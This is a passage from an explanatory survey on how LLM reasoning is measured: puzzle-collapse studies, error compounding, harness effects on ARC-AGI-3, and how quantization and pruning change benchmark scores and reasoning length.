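| 10 | 1,023 | 90% | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 66% | 2% | about 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 4% | about 0 | about 0 |

A model that gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99.99% of the time solves the puzzle 90% of the time with ten disks, but only 4% of the time with fifteen. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate makes success fall steeply over a few disks. An abrupt collapse is therefore poor evidence that a model has no procedure, because a good but slightly unreliable procedure would collapse in the same way.

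The unit of accuracy also matters. Lawsen gives the formula for tokens and calculates that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has a less than 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. At ten tokens per move, 99.99% accuracy per token is about 99.9% per move, so the middle column of the table applies.

The puzzle study's data don't fit any column. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which requires an accuracy of roughly 99.9% per move. At that rate it should have solved about three-quarters of eight-disk puzzles, but the models' performance was collapsing by then. An accuracy of 99% predicts the collapse at eight disks, but also failure on a quarter of five-disk puzzles. A constant error rate would also put the first error at a similar point in any long puzzle, but Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and erred before move 50 with twelve.

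Differences between puzzles are even harder to reconcile with the formula. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which takes 11 moves, about nine times in ten. Claude failed at that size, and in River Crossing it typically made its first mistake after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models' training data contained few of them. This may well be right, but nobody outside the companies can check the training data.

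So at least one of the formula's assumptions is false. The error rate seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, which would match repeated-run experiments in which models become less consistent as their reasoning gets longer. Errors may also depend on one another, since a model that gets one disk's position wrong will probably make several bad moves in a row. The formula also doesn't account for corrections, although a reasoning model can fix a mistake in its draft before answering.

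Critics also blamed the collapse on sampling. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so over thousands of tokens it will occasionally pick a bad one even when its first choice was right. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token. The collapse remained, and in two puzzles it came at smaller sizes. With sampling, R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers and collapsed at nine disks, but at temperature zero it collapsed at eight. In Blocks World the collapse moved from 30 blocks to four. Unlucky draws were therefore not the main cause. Errors could still compound without sampling, because a model's first choice can itself be wrong at some steps.

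### One move at a time

Gemini 2.5 Pro began to fail at Tower of Hanoi puzzles with around eight disks even when it did not have to give the whole solution in one answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the resulting position, and repeated this to the end of the puzzle. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The length of a single answer therefore does not fully explain the failures.

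They also let two copies of the model take turns, each proposing the next few moves after reading its partner's. This setup did worse, and problems began at four disks. In most trials the pair made only legal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reduced the burden further by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The models also saw the full history of their moves. They no longer had to remember where the disks were, yet they collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. With eight disks, when they returned to a position they had already visited, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about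 40% of the time.

This failure is striking because a player who knows the trick doesn't need to plan ahead. On every other move, the player shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A model with the earlier moves in its context has all the information it needs to apply this rule.

Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and of one that picks legal moves at random. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of choices have identical probabilities and 1 when they have no choices in common. With more disks, the models diverged further from both players. The researchers infer that the models were repeating fixed habits that had worked on smaller towers, rather than solving the puzzle or exploring it. In their view, a model that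 writes the whole solution at once may do better because it can reproduce a sequence from its training data.

That reading supports the expectation that reasoning is a pattern tied to training, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers ran each test once, on one puzzle, and the two models in the tool experiment were not using a reasoning mode. Feeding a model a growing record of its own failed moves might also encourage it to repeat them, in which case the loops would reflect the set-up as much as the model.

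### Nine puzzles in 2026

Newer models can solve harder puzzles before they start to fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of the four from the Apple study as well as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and graph colouring. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main subject of the Apple study, was among the weaker models. Averaged over the models, success fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels.

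Individual models did well on some puzzles and poorly on others. GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels of Boolean satisfiability, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions at once. But it failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, where only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. DeepSeek was also the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. If the models had a general procedure for careful step-by-step work, their performance should have been more consistent across puzzles.

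Utsho and colleagues go further and conclude that the models depend on brittle, puzzle-specific shortcuts. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, while pattern matching would collapse suddenly. But by their paper's own formula for how errors compound in the Tower of Hanoi, a sound procedure with a small error rate would also collapse suddenly. They define the threshold of collapse as the level at which accuracy falls fastest, and since even a gentle decline has such a point, finding one doesn't show that the collapse was sudden.

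The detailed results are also open to doubt. The levels are meant to be comparable across puzzles, but every model solved the first three levels of Rubik's Cube, while only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved the easiest Sudoku. The Sudoku prompt presents the grid as a string of 81 characters, so some models may have lost track of positions in the string. In Checker Jumping, the published checking procedure requires a piece to jump over another piece but doesn't check the colour, so it would accept some illegal moves. The paper reports one outcome for each model at each level, without giving the number of repeat runs. Utsho and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the puzzles, or close variants, in training. The study is good evidence that models of this generation still had limits on such puzzles, though only weak evidence of exactly where those limits were or what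 caused them.

### Known problems with altered wording

A larger puzzle is less familiar and also takes more steps, so either could cause a failure. Changing only the surface of a problem keeps the number of steps the same. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, some of whom later worked on the Apple puzzle study. They turned problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. A model that had learned the method would do equally well on every version, but the models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed.

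In another variant, the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In the egg problem, they might add that five of the unbroken eggs were smaller than average. The correct answer would still be 52, but a model that subtracted the five would answer 47. One such clause lowered performance by as much as 65%.

The result resembles the one in DataAlchemy, where models learned a rule that worked on every training example and nowhere else. School problems seldom contain unnecessary numbers, so the rule "use every number" works until someone adds one. A more charitable explanation is that people assume a question mentions things for a reason, and a model trained on human writing may have learned that convention along with the arithmetic. To tell these explanations apart, a test would have to vary the added clause, for example by leaving out its number. In either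 case, the figures cover only models from 2024 and earlier, among which the failure was widespread, and the models of 2026 would need to be tested separately.

### New environments and the harness

Testers can alter GSM8K and the Tower of Hanoi, but both are well represented on the web. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, instead uses new interactive games. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at the time of release scored 0.50%.

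By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that gives a model its task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. On the same day, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9% for the model, using a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it at each step.

A player in these games has to remember what it has learned. Suppose a model discovers that touching a red tile ends the game. If the harness later drops that part of the record, the model may touch another red tile, and its behaviour will look incoherent even if it reasons perfectly from the text it still has. A harness that keeps a short list of discovered rules would prevent the mistake without any change to the model.

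The gap of 37 percentage points shows that both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. With different memory management, the same model solved nearly all the games it had failed on the standard harness, so those failures do not show that it was incapable of solving them. The 99.9% score also reflects the surrounding software, which helped keep the model's play coherent.

The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, because every model runs on the same standard harness. The rise from 0.50% is therefore a real improvement and not a product of better software around the model. The harness still isn't neutral, because a model trained to work with a particular way of managing context could be at a disadvantage without it. The games had also become less unfamiliar as a kind of problem, since developers had six months after the release to prepare for them.

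More support from the harness doesn't always help. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, a tool that tracked the disks and blocked illegal moves made Claude and DeepSeek collapse sooner. A researcher comparing a model with its compressed copy would therefore need to run both on the same harness, and preferably on more than one. The copy might still solve each step correctly when the software manages the record, but have lost the ability to manage a long record itself.

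## Benchmark scores before and after compression

Undisclosed training data matter less when researchers compare a model with its own compressed copy, because both come from the same training. In the standard design, researchers test the original and increasingly compressed copies, for example at 8, 4 and 3 bits, on the same questions to find the collapse point, where accuracy falls steeply.

The collapse point has no agreed definition. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* places it where the score drops by more than half between two compression strengths, so its position depends partly on which strengths the researchers tried. Some comparisons also change the software along with the weights. The same paper obtained the full DeepSeek-R1's scores through DeepSeek's online service but ran the compressed copies in a different program.

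### Eight, four and three bits

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Six were Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The seventh, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The five benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 (mixed mathematics problems) and AIME-120 (four years of AIME papers).

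Besides weights and activations, the researchers quantized the KV cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. The cache grows with every token, so a long chain of thought takes up a lot of memory. The table shows the change in the distilled Qwen models' average score over the five tests, in percentage points. Each cell gives the result for the best method tried.

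| Quantized parts | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and cache at 8 bits | +0.96 | +0.88 | +1.03 | +0.64 |
| Weights at 4 bits | −1.36 | +0.57 | −1.59 | −0.82 |
| Weights at 3 bits | −10.65 | −4.46 | −2.79 | −3.23 |
| Weights, activations and cache at 4 bits | −10.33 | −10.36 | −4.46 | −2.33 |

Liu and colleagues call a loss of up to 1 point "lossless" and a loss of 3 points or more "risky". By that standard, 8 bits is safe at every size, 4-bit weights are safe or nearly so, and 3-bit weights are risky for most of the models.

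Picking the best method after seeing the scores makes these results look slightly better than they are. All four 8-bit copies appear to outperform their originals, but this is more likely due to that selection than to any benefit from rounding. On the 32B model at 8 bits, the best method gained 0.64 points, while SmoothQuant lost 1.57. A company that has to choose its method in advance should expect a change between those two figures.

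A compression method that doesn't suit a model can do far more damage than another method using the same number of bits. With a 4-bit cache, one method lowered the 7B model's average score by 1.71 points, while another, QuaRot, lowered it from 63.30% to 6.25%. Liu and colleagues trace QuaRot's failure to huge outliers in the biases, which are fixed numbers that the layer adds to its results before storing them. The same problem appeared in the earlier rounding example, where one large weight forced a coarse grid on all the small ones. The successful method avoids it by rounding the results before adding the biases.

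How a model learned to reason may also affect how much accuracy it loses under compression. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, lost 14.98 points on AIME-120, while the distilled Qwen model of the same size lost 9.98. Liu and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning produces more specialised and therefore more fragile behaviour. But the two models differ in more than their training method.

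For a user with limited memory, a large model at low precision can be a better choice than a small one at full precision, even when compression has made the large model clearly worse than its original. The two 32B models at 3 bits each take up about 14.5 gigabytes, roughly as much as the 7B model at 16 bits, and they scored about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

### Hard tests collapse first

When Liu and colleagues stored the 32B model's weights, activations and cache at 4 bits, its score fell by 4.17 points on AIME-120 and 1.40 on MATH-500, but did not fall on GSM8K. Across these three mathematics tests, the loss increased with difficulty.

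One possible reason is that errors compound, as in the formula from the puzzle studies, so the same loss of accuracy per step does more harm on longer problems. Suppose compression lowers a model's accuracy from 99.9% to 99% per step. Its chance of solving a ten-step problem without error falls from 99% to 90%, while its chance on a hundred-step problem falls from 90% to 37%. As with the puzzles, the formula is too simple to predict more than the direction of the effect.

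Harder benchmarks do not always show larger losses. The same 4-bit model lost 6.06 points on GPQA-Diamond but none on LiveCodeBench, which had the lowest score of the five before compression.

The contrast between tests is much larger in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, which compressed the 70B distilled Llama model more severely. The paper used AIME 2024 and two easier tests, FOLIO and Temporal Sequences. FOLIO asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises, and Temporal Sequences asks when a person could have been free, given a timeline of their day. GPTQ is a common quantization method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, and SparseGPT is a pruning method. Scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

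| Version of the 70B model | AIME 2024 | Logic (FOLIO) | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 65.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 66.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 46.7 | 71.8 | 99.3 |
| Half the weights pruned (SparseGPT) | 23.3 | 71.6 | 97.6 |

The pruned model retained 36% of its AIME score, 90% of its logic score and 98% of its temporal score. Some of this difference comes from guessing, which would score about 33% on the logic test and 25% on the temporal test, but almost nothing on AIME, where the answer is a whole number.

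The paper also reports results for pruning this model in smaller steps, with one run per step. The last column shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one on MuSiQue, a test of general knowledge in which the model must combine several facts without looking anything up.

| Weights pruned | AIME 2024 | Logic | Temporal | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 13.0 |
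| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 0.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 0.0 |

The model's score collapsed on AIME once 40% to 50% of its weights were removed, but on the temporal test only at 60% to 70%. A company that checked only the temporal test could remove 60% of the weights, see a score of 95.6%, and deploy a model that no longer solved a single AIME problem. At 80%, the model scored below chance on both of the easier tests, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

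This pattern partly fits the expectation that a reusable procedure would survive moderate damage and then fail steeply. But the limit differs from test to test, so no single threshold separates a sound model from a broken one. Compounding errors could also explain the steep fall, as in the puzzle studies.

Von Rad and colleagues also pruned the same 70B model, with the same method and at the same strength, and tested it on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. Its score fell from 92.95% to 88.40%, so it kept 95% of its original score, compared with 36% on AIME.

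The full DeepSeek-R1 did not clearly collapse even at 1.58 bits per weight. Its average score on AIME and the two easier tests fell from 83.1% to 78.7%, while the distilled models already did poorly at 3 bits. The full model's size may explain some of this difference, but it was also compressed with a different method, which compresses sensitive parts less than the rest. In the 2.51-bit version, about 88% of the weights have that precision and the others have between 4 and 32 bits.

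### One problem in thirty

At 2.51 bits, R1 appeared to improve on AIME 2024, from 73.3% to 76.7%. The test has 30 problems, so the model solved 23 instead of 22. Each version was run only once, and a model that samples its tokens at random can easily gain or lose one problem between runs with no change to its weights.

The 70B model's apparent gain at 4 bits is just as small. Over three runs of 30 problems, its score rose from 59 correct attempts out of 90 to 60. The uncompressed model's score differed by 2.3 points between the three-run average (65.6%) and the single run (63.3%). Neither result is evidence that quantization helped, or that it did no harm. The fall at 3 bits, from 59 correct attempts to 42, is much harder to attribute to chance. Even so, 90 attempts at 30 problems are less informative than attempts at 90 different problems, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same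 ones.

Small score differences mean more on benchmarks with more questions. One question is worth 3.3 points on AIME 2024, 0.8 on AIME-120 and 0.4 on Temporal Sequences, which has 250 questions. Von Rad and colleagues remove sampling randomness by setting the temperature to zero, and they publish confidence intervals for the remaining uncertainty. Their 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B keep 87.41% of its reasoning score with AWQ, a method that protects the weights that matter most to the activations, and 81.20% with GPTQ. The intervals are 77.0% to 97.8% for AWQ and 71.4% to 91.0% for GPTQ, so it's unclear which method is better.

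A large difference can also be an artefact if the original score is wrong. In the same study, the uncompressed Qwen-3 with 32 billion parameters scored 71.72% on GSM8K, below the 4-billion version's 84.53%. The larger model is unlikely to be so much worse at school arithmetic. It may have written answers in a form that the marking program missed, or reached its length limit before finishing. After pruning, it scored 72.55% with one method and 0.84% with another, but any retention figure based on the original score is unreliable.

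### Does compression damage knowledge or reasoning more?

*UniComp*, published in February 2026, draws on more than 40 datasets. Its main finding is that compressed models have a "knowledge bias", meaning they keep most of their factual knowledge but lose much of their ability to reason in several steps. After the pruning method Wanda removed half its weights, Llama-3.1-8B kept 83.66% of its knowledge score and 40.15% of its reasoning score. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* concludes instead that pruning and distillation harm memorized knowledge more than reasoning.

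"Knowledge" has a different meaning in each of the two papers. The knowledge score of von Rad and colleagues is the average retention on five multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to recognise the right option. Some of these tests measure common sense more than factual knowledge. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in PIQA it picks the right way to do an everyday physical task. On MuSiQue, a model must recall facts without being given any options and then combine them. It might have to name the birthplace of the person who directed a certain film. A model with a damaged memory could still pick out a birthplace from a list of four but be unable to produce one without the list.

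Guessing also inflates retention on multiple-choice tests. If $g$ is the score from random guessing, a corrected retention is

$$\frac{s_{\text{compressed}}-g}{s_{\text{original}}-g}.$$

The next table applies this to the pruned Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU tests a broad range of academic subjects, and ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

| Test | Original | Pruned | Plain retention | Corrected for guessing |
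|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.38 | 40.59 | 66% | 43% |
| ARC, hard set | 53.50 | 44.97 | 84% | 70% |
| ARC, easy set | 77.74 | 68.18 | 88% | 82% |
| HellaSwag | 79.12 | 68.23 | 86% | 80% |
| PIQA | 80.69 | 76.01 | 94% | 85% |
| GSM8K (reasoning) | 76.80 | 19.48 | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500 (reasoning) | 30.20 | 7.60 | 25% | 25% |
| GPQA-Diamond (reasoning) | 33.33 | 23.30 | 70% | 0% |

Correcting for guessing lowers average knowledge retention from 84% to 72% and average reasoning retention from 40% to 17%. These averages count the pruned model's GPQA-Diamond score as zero because it was slightly below chance. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the gap that von Rad and colleagues report. But the pruned model retained only 43% on MMLU, the broadest test of learned facts in the group, far less than on the common-sense tests. The claim that compression spares factual knowledge is therefore too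 strong for this model.

The opposite claim, that pruning harms recall more than difficult mathematics, also has problems. Its most direct support is the 70B model's fall on MuSiQue from 14 correct answers out of 100 at 30% pruning to 6 at 40%, while its AIME score dropped by only two problems. This was a single run, though a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers also fell. Which ability suffers more is less clear at 50% pruning, where the model kept 36% of its AIME score and about half of its exact matches on MuSiQue, averaged over three runs. The main comparison by von Rad and colleagues also uses 50% pruning, and at that level the two papers' results agree in direction. In this model, recall seems to suffer earlier, and difficult mathematics seems to suffer more once pruning is severe.

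*When Reasoning Meets Compression* attributes the loss of knowledge to having fewer weights, so it recommends quantization, which keeps all the weights, for tasks that depend on knowledge. The 3-bit results count against this explanation. Quantizing the 70B model to 3 bits with GPTQ removed no weights but cut its exact-match score on MuSiQue from 13.3% to 4.7%, while pruning half the weights cut it to 6.7%. At 4 bits the score was still 10.3%, so the recommendation holds only for mild quantization.

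The number of weights may still matter for models trained at different sizes. The distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters scored 64% as high as the 70B version on AIME, but only 21% as high on the lenient MuSiQue measure. When the researchers gave the smaller model relevant documents, its lenient score rose from 4.43 to 14.52, so missing facts were part of the problem. It still gave only 2 exact answers in 100, which suggests that missing facts were not the only problem. These results are evidence about what a small model can store, but only weak evidence about what happens when someone removes weights from a large one.

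Neither paper's rule holds for every model. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.36% of its knowledge score and 79.23% of its reasoning score, losing much less reasoning than Llama-3.1-8B did under the same pruning. To find which part of the network was responsible, they pruned only the attention layers, only the feed-forward layers, or only one half of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing about 10% of all weights in each test. Knowledge retention stayed above 92%, but reasoning retention fell to between 10% and 21%. This result is hard to interpret because reasoning retention was higher, at about 40%, when they removed half of the weights across the whole model.

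Distilled models had a similar gap between knowledge and reasoning. The two Minitron models were distilled from Llama-3.1-8B and are about half its size, one made by removing layers and the other by making the layers narrower. The model with fewer layers kept 92.25% of the knowledge score but only 46.96% of the reasoning score, while the narrower one kept 95.12% and 61.35%. On GSM8K, they scored 29.95% and 51.63% respectively, although both went through the same distillation procedure. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of layers.

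### Four-bit losses from 1% to 70%

Other researchers report far larger losses at 4 bits. *InfiJanice* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that quantization can reduce mathematical accuracy by up to 69.81%. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group, reports a maximum loss of 32.39%. These figures appear to conflict with losses of about 1%.

The figures differ partly because they are calculated differently. Liu and colleagues report the drop in percentage points, while the two larger figures are relative losses, the drop divided by the original score. The same drop in points gives a larger relative loss when the original score is lower. The table shows five 4-bit results calculated both ways. MATH is the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes.

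| Model and test | Method | Before | After | Points lost | Relative loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | GPTQ | 23.98 | 7.24 | 16.74 | 69.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | GPTQ | 72.48 | 69.60 | 2.88 | 4.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | AWQ | 50.72 | 46.44 | 4.28 | 8.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | AWQ | 30.20 | 22.00 | 8.20 | 27.2% | von Rad and colleagues |
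| Distilled Qwen-32B, average of five tests | AWQ | 74.49 | 73.67 | 0.82 | 1.1% | Liu and colleagues |

Relative losses can be misleading when the original score is near zero. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B's score on AIME problems fell from 3.33% to 0%, which is a relative loss of 100% even though the model could hardly solve any of the problems before.

Model size also matters, since smaller models lost more even in percentage points. With GPTQ on MATH, Qwen2.5 models lost 16.74 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 12.54 at 1.5 billion, 8.28 at 3 billion and 2.88 at 7 billion. The 69.81% figure comes from a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the largest that Liu and colleagues tested.

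But model size cannot fully explain the losses. With 4-bit AWQ, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 18.14 points on MATH, while the distilled reasoning model of the same size lost an average of 1.36 points across five tests. Reasoning models write much longer solutions, which may give them more chances to correct a mistake. The two results also come from studies with different tests and settings, and neither study isolated the effect of solution length.

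The choice of compression method can make a large difference to a model's score, and the better method varies between models. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters lost 19.31 points on GSM8K with GPTQ and 1.26 with AWQ, but the 0.6-billion version did worse with AWQ. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* describes all 4-bit results as similar to the originals, but in its own scores, the distilled Llama-8B with GPTQ fell from 81.5% to 65.9% on the easy temporal test and stayed at 42.2% on AIME. Compression usually lowers scores most on hard tests.

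The measured loss also depends on the test procedure. In the table, Llama-3.1-8B loses 8.4% of its score under 4-bit AWQ in one study and 27.2% in another. The uncompressed model's scores, 50.72% and 30.20%, are also about 20 points apart. The studies used different selections of problems and different prompts, and the one with the larger loss put four worked examples before each question. Results from different papers therefore can't be combined into a single figure for the loss from 4-bit compression.

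The 32.39% figure, for Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ on MATH, is also uncertain because it doesn't match the scores in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*. Those scores, 18.6 before compression and 14.94 after, give a relative loss of about 20%. In *InfiJanice*, Li and colleagues tested the same combination and found 23%.

When a reasoning model has at least several billion parameters, a well-matched 4-bit method usually lowers its scores on these benchmarks by only a point or two, but the loss can be larger. In a single run with 4-bit GPTQ, a 4-billion-parameter model distilled from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models lost 5.9 points on the logic test and 8.0 on the temporal one, and solved 8 AIME problems instead of 11.

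### Training with the rounding in place

In all of these comparisons, engineers rounded the model's weights after training. Quantization-aware training instead continues training with rounding switched on. The software keeps the precise weights but calculates every answer with rounded versions, so the error that training minimizes includes the error from rounding. If a weight of 0.14 has to be stored as 0.1, other weights can shift to make up for the missing 0.04.

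Training adjusts each weight by calculating how a slight change to it would affect the error. When weights are rounded, a slight change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated effect would be zero. The usual solution is to ignore the rounding in that calculation and adjust the precise weight as if it had been used directly. Once the weight has moved far enough, its rounded value jumps to the next point on the grid.

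*When Reasoning Meets Compression* describes variants such as BitDistiller, which uses the full-precision model as a teacher for its own low-bit copy, and BitNet, which trains a model with 1-bit weights from the start. Retraining takes far more computing power than rounding, and engineers outside the company that built a model seldom have its original data. If they use other data, a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of compression, for the same reason it can't with distillation.

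A brief repair after rounding takes less computation. Li and colleagues collected problems that the original model solved and the quantized copy failed, and located the step where the copy first went wrong. They then trained the copy to prefer better continuations from such points over worse ones. They report that 332 examples and three to five minutes on one graphics chip restored its mathematical accuracy to the original level. If so little training is enough, rounding probably hadn't erased the methods these models use, at least not beyond easy recovery. Similarly, in DataAlchemy, a handful of new examples repaired failures on new operations. Li and colleagues took their training problems from the MATH collection, excluding the MATH-500 test problems, so their result may not carry over to tasks other than mathematics of that kind.

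Pruned models can score higher without retraining if the pruning uses different sample text. Pruning methods run this text through the model to decide which weights to remove, and by default it is ordinary web text. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems instead, the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B after SparseGPT pruning rose from 36.92% to 55.04%, compared with 76.80% for the uncompressed model. So some of the loss of reasoning came from the choice of sample text. The new sample included GSM8K training problems, which may have favoured the model on that test. The same change did not reliably help quantized models, and it lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's HellaSwag score from 79.55% to 54.67%.

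It is unclear how far these results apply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Von Rad and colleagues tested one such model, Qwen-3-30B-A3B. Its perplexity rose from 6.09 to 6.23 after Wanda removed half of the weights, but to 8.10 with 4-bit GPTQ and 8.70 with AWQ. Quantization therefore did more harm than pruning, whereas in ordinary models it had usually done less. Yet DeepSeek-R1, also a mixture-of-experts model, kept most of its accuracy when quantized to under 2 bits with a method that spared its sensitive parts. An engineer compressing a newer mixture-of-experts model would have to test the method on that model, using problems as hard as the ones it will be given.

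## What compression changes behind the score

A compressed model can score about the same as the original while working very differently. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, solved 94 of 100 GSM8K problems at full precision and 93 after one compression method reduced its weights to 3 bits. But its average chain of thought grew from 1,139 tokens to 2,508. The compressed copy might well be slower as a result, though someone who compared only the scores would expect it to be cheaper to run.

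### Longer reasoning for the same answer

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, obtained this result while measuring how quantization affects the length of reasoning. If the original writes $L_o$ tokens on average and the quantized copy writes $L_q$, the token inflation is

$$\frac{L_q-L_o}{L_o}\times 100\%.$$

The table gives the average inflation over six reasoning benchmarks for two models. HQQ is a quantization method that needs no sample text.

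| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | Qwen3-30B, 4 bits | Qwen3-30B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 12.0% | 48.7% | 3.7% | 19.0% |
| AWQ | 8.2% | 276.1% | 14.4% | 32.8% |
| HQQ | 6.0% | 292.1% | 3.9% | 60.1% |
| Plain rounding | 42.5% | not tested | 43.0% | not tested |

Plain rounding to 4 bits slightly raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, from 74.8% to 75.6%, but made its reasoning 43% longer. In tests by Lian and colleagues, 4-bit models generated each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the originals, but at 1.3 times the speed, a model that writes 43% more tokens still takes about 10% longer overall. The same researchers saw a smaller slowdown on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems, which took the original Qwen3-4B 285 seconds and a 4-bit copy 292.

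The largest figures in the table overstate the typical change. The 276% average for AWQ includes a rise of 957% on one programming benchmark, and without that benchmark the average would be 140%. The AWQ copy wrote almost 50,000 tokens per problem on that benchmark, so many of its runs probably got stuck repeating the same text. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which can make such loops more likely because no random choice breaks the repetition.

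*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports far less inflation. Quantization lengthened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 2% to 3% on 1,319 GSM8K problems, each run three times with random sampling. The increase was statistically significant because there were so many problems, but a user would hardly notice it, since the length varied by about 19% between runs of the same model.

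The two findings are compatible. The 4-bit methods other than plain rounding also changed Qwen3-4B's reasoning length on GSM8K by less than 6%. GSM8K is easy for these models, and reasoning length usually grew more on harder tests and at 3 bits. The Qwen3-8B experiment stopped every run at 8,192 tokens, which limited how much very long reasoning chains could raise the average length.

### Right answers that the model abandons

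Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* that quantized models often reason for longer and still give the wrong answer. They tested five reasoning models and examined one, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in most detail. Quantizing its weights to 3 bits with AWQ reduced its accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and increased its average chain of thought from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

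The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers by cause, after its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted a failure as overthinking if the model reached the correct solution but didn't give it as its answer. In the egg problem, a model might work out 52, then wonder whether "break" means the eggs are still there, and answer 60.

| Version of the 1.5B model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Overthinking errors | Share of errors |
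|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 265 | 139 | 52% |

The paper's headline figure, that models had already found the right answer in up to 52% of failures, comes from the most extreme case in this table. With GPTQ, overthinking errors and other errors both doubled, so the share due to overthinking barely changed. Overthinking doesn't account for all the damage under AWQ. If models received credit for every correct answer they found and then abandoned, the AWQ model's accuracy would rise to about 75% and the original's to 89%.

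Across 28 combinations of model and quantization method, the copies that lost the most accuracy also tended to reason at greater length, with a rank correlation of −0.73. There are exceptions. Applying 3-bit AWQ to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut its accuracy on AIME problems from 44.4% to 12.2%, but its average reasoning length only rose from 14,500 to 14,800 tokens.

### From rounding errors to "wait"

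Lotfi and colleagues trace overthinking to the moments when a model is unsure what to write next. Before writing each token, the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Rounding the weights shifts these scores slightly. For example, when a model is choosing between "so" and "wait", rounding might raise the logit of "wait" by 1 relative to that of "so".

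| Situation | Original lead of "so" | Chance of "wait" before rounding | Chance of "wait" after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is nearly certain | 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
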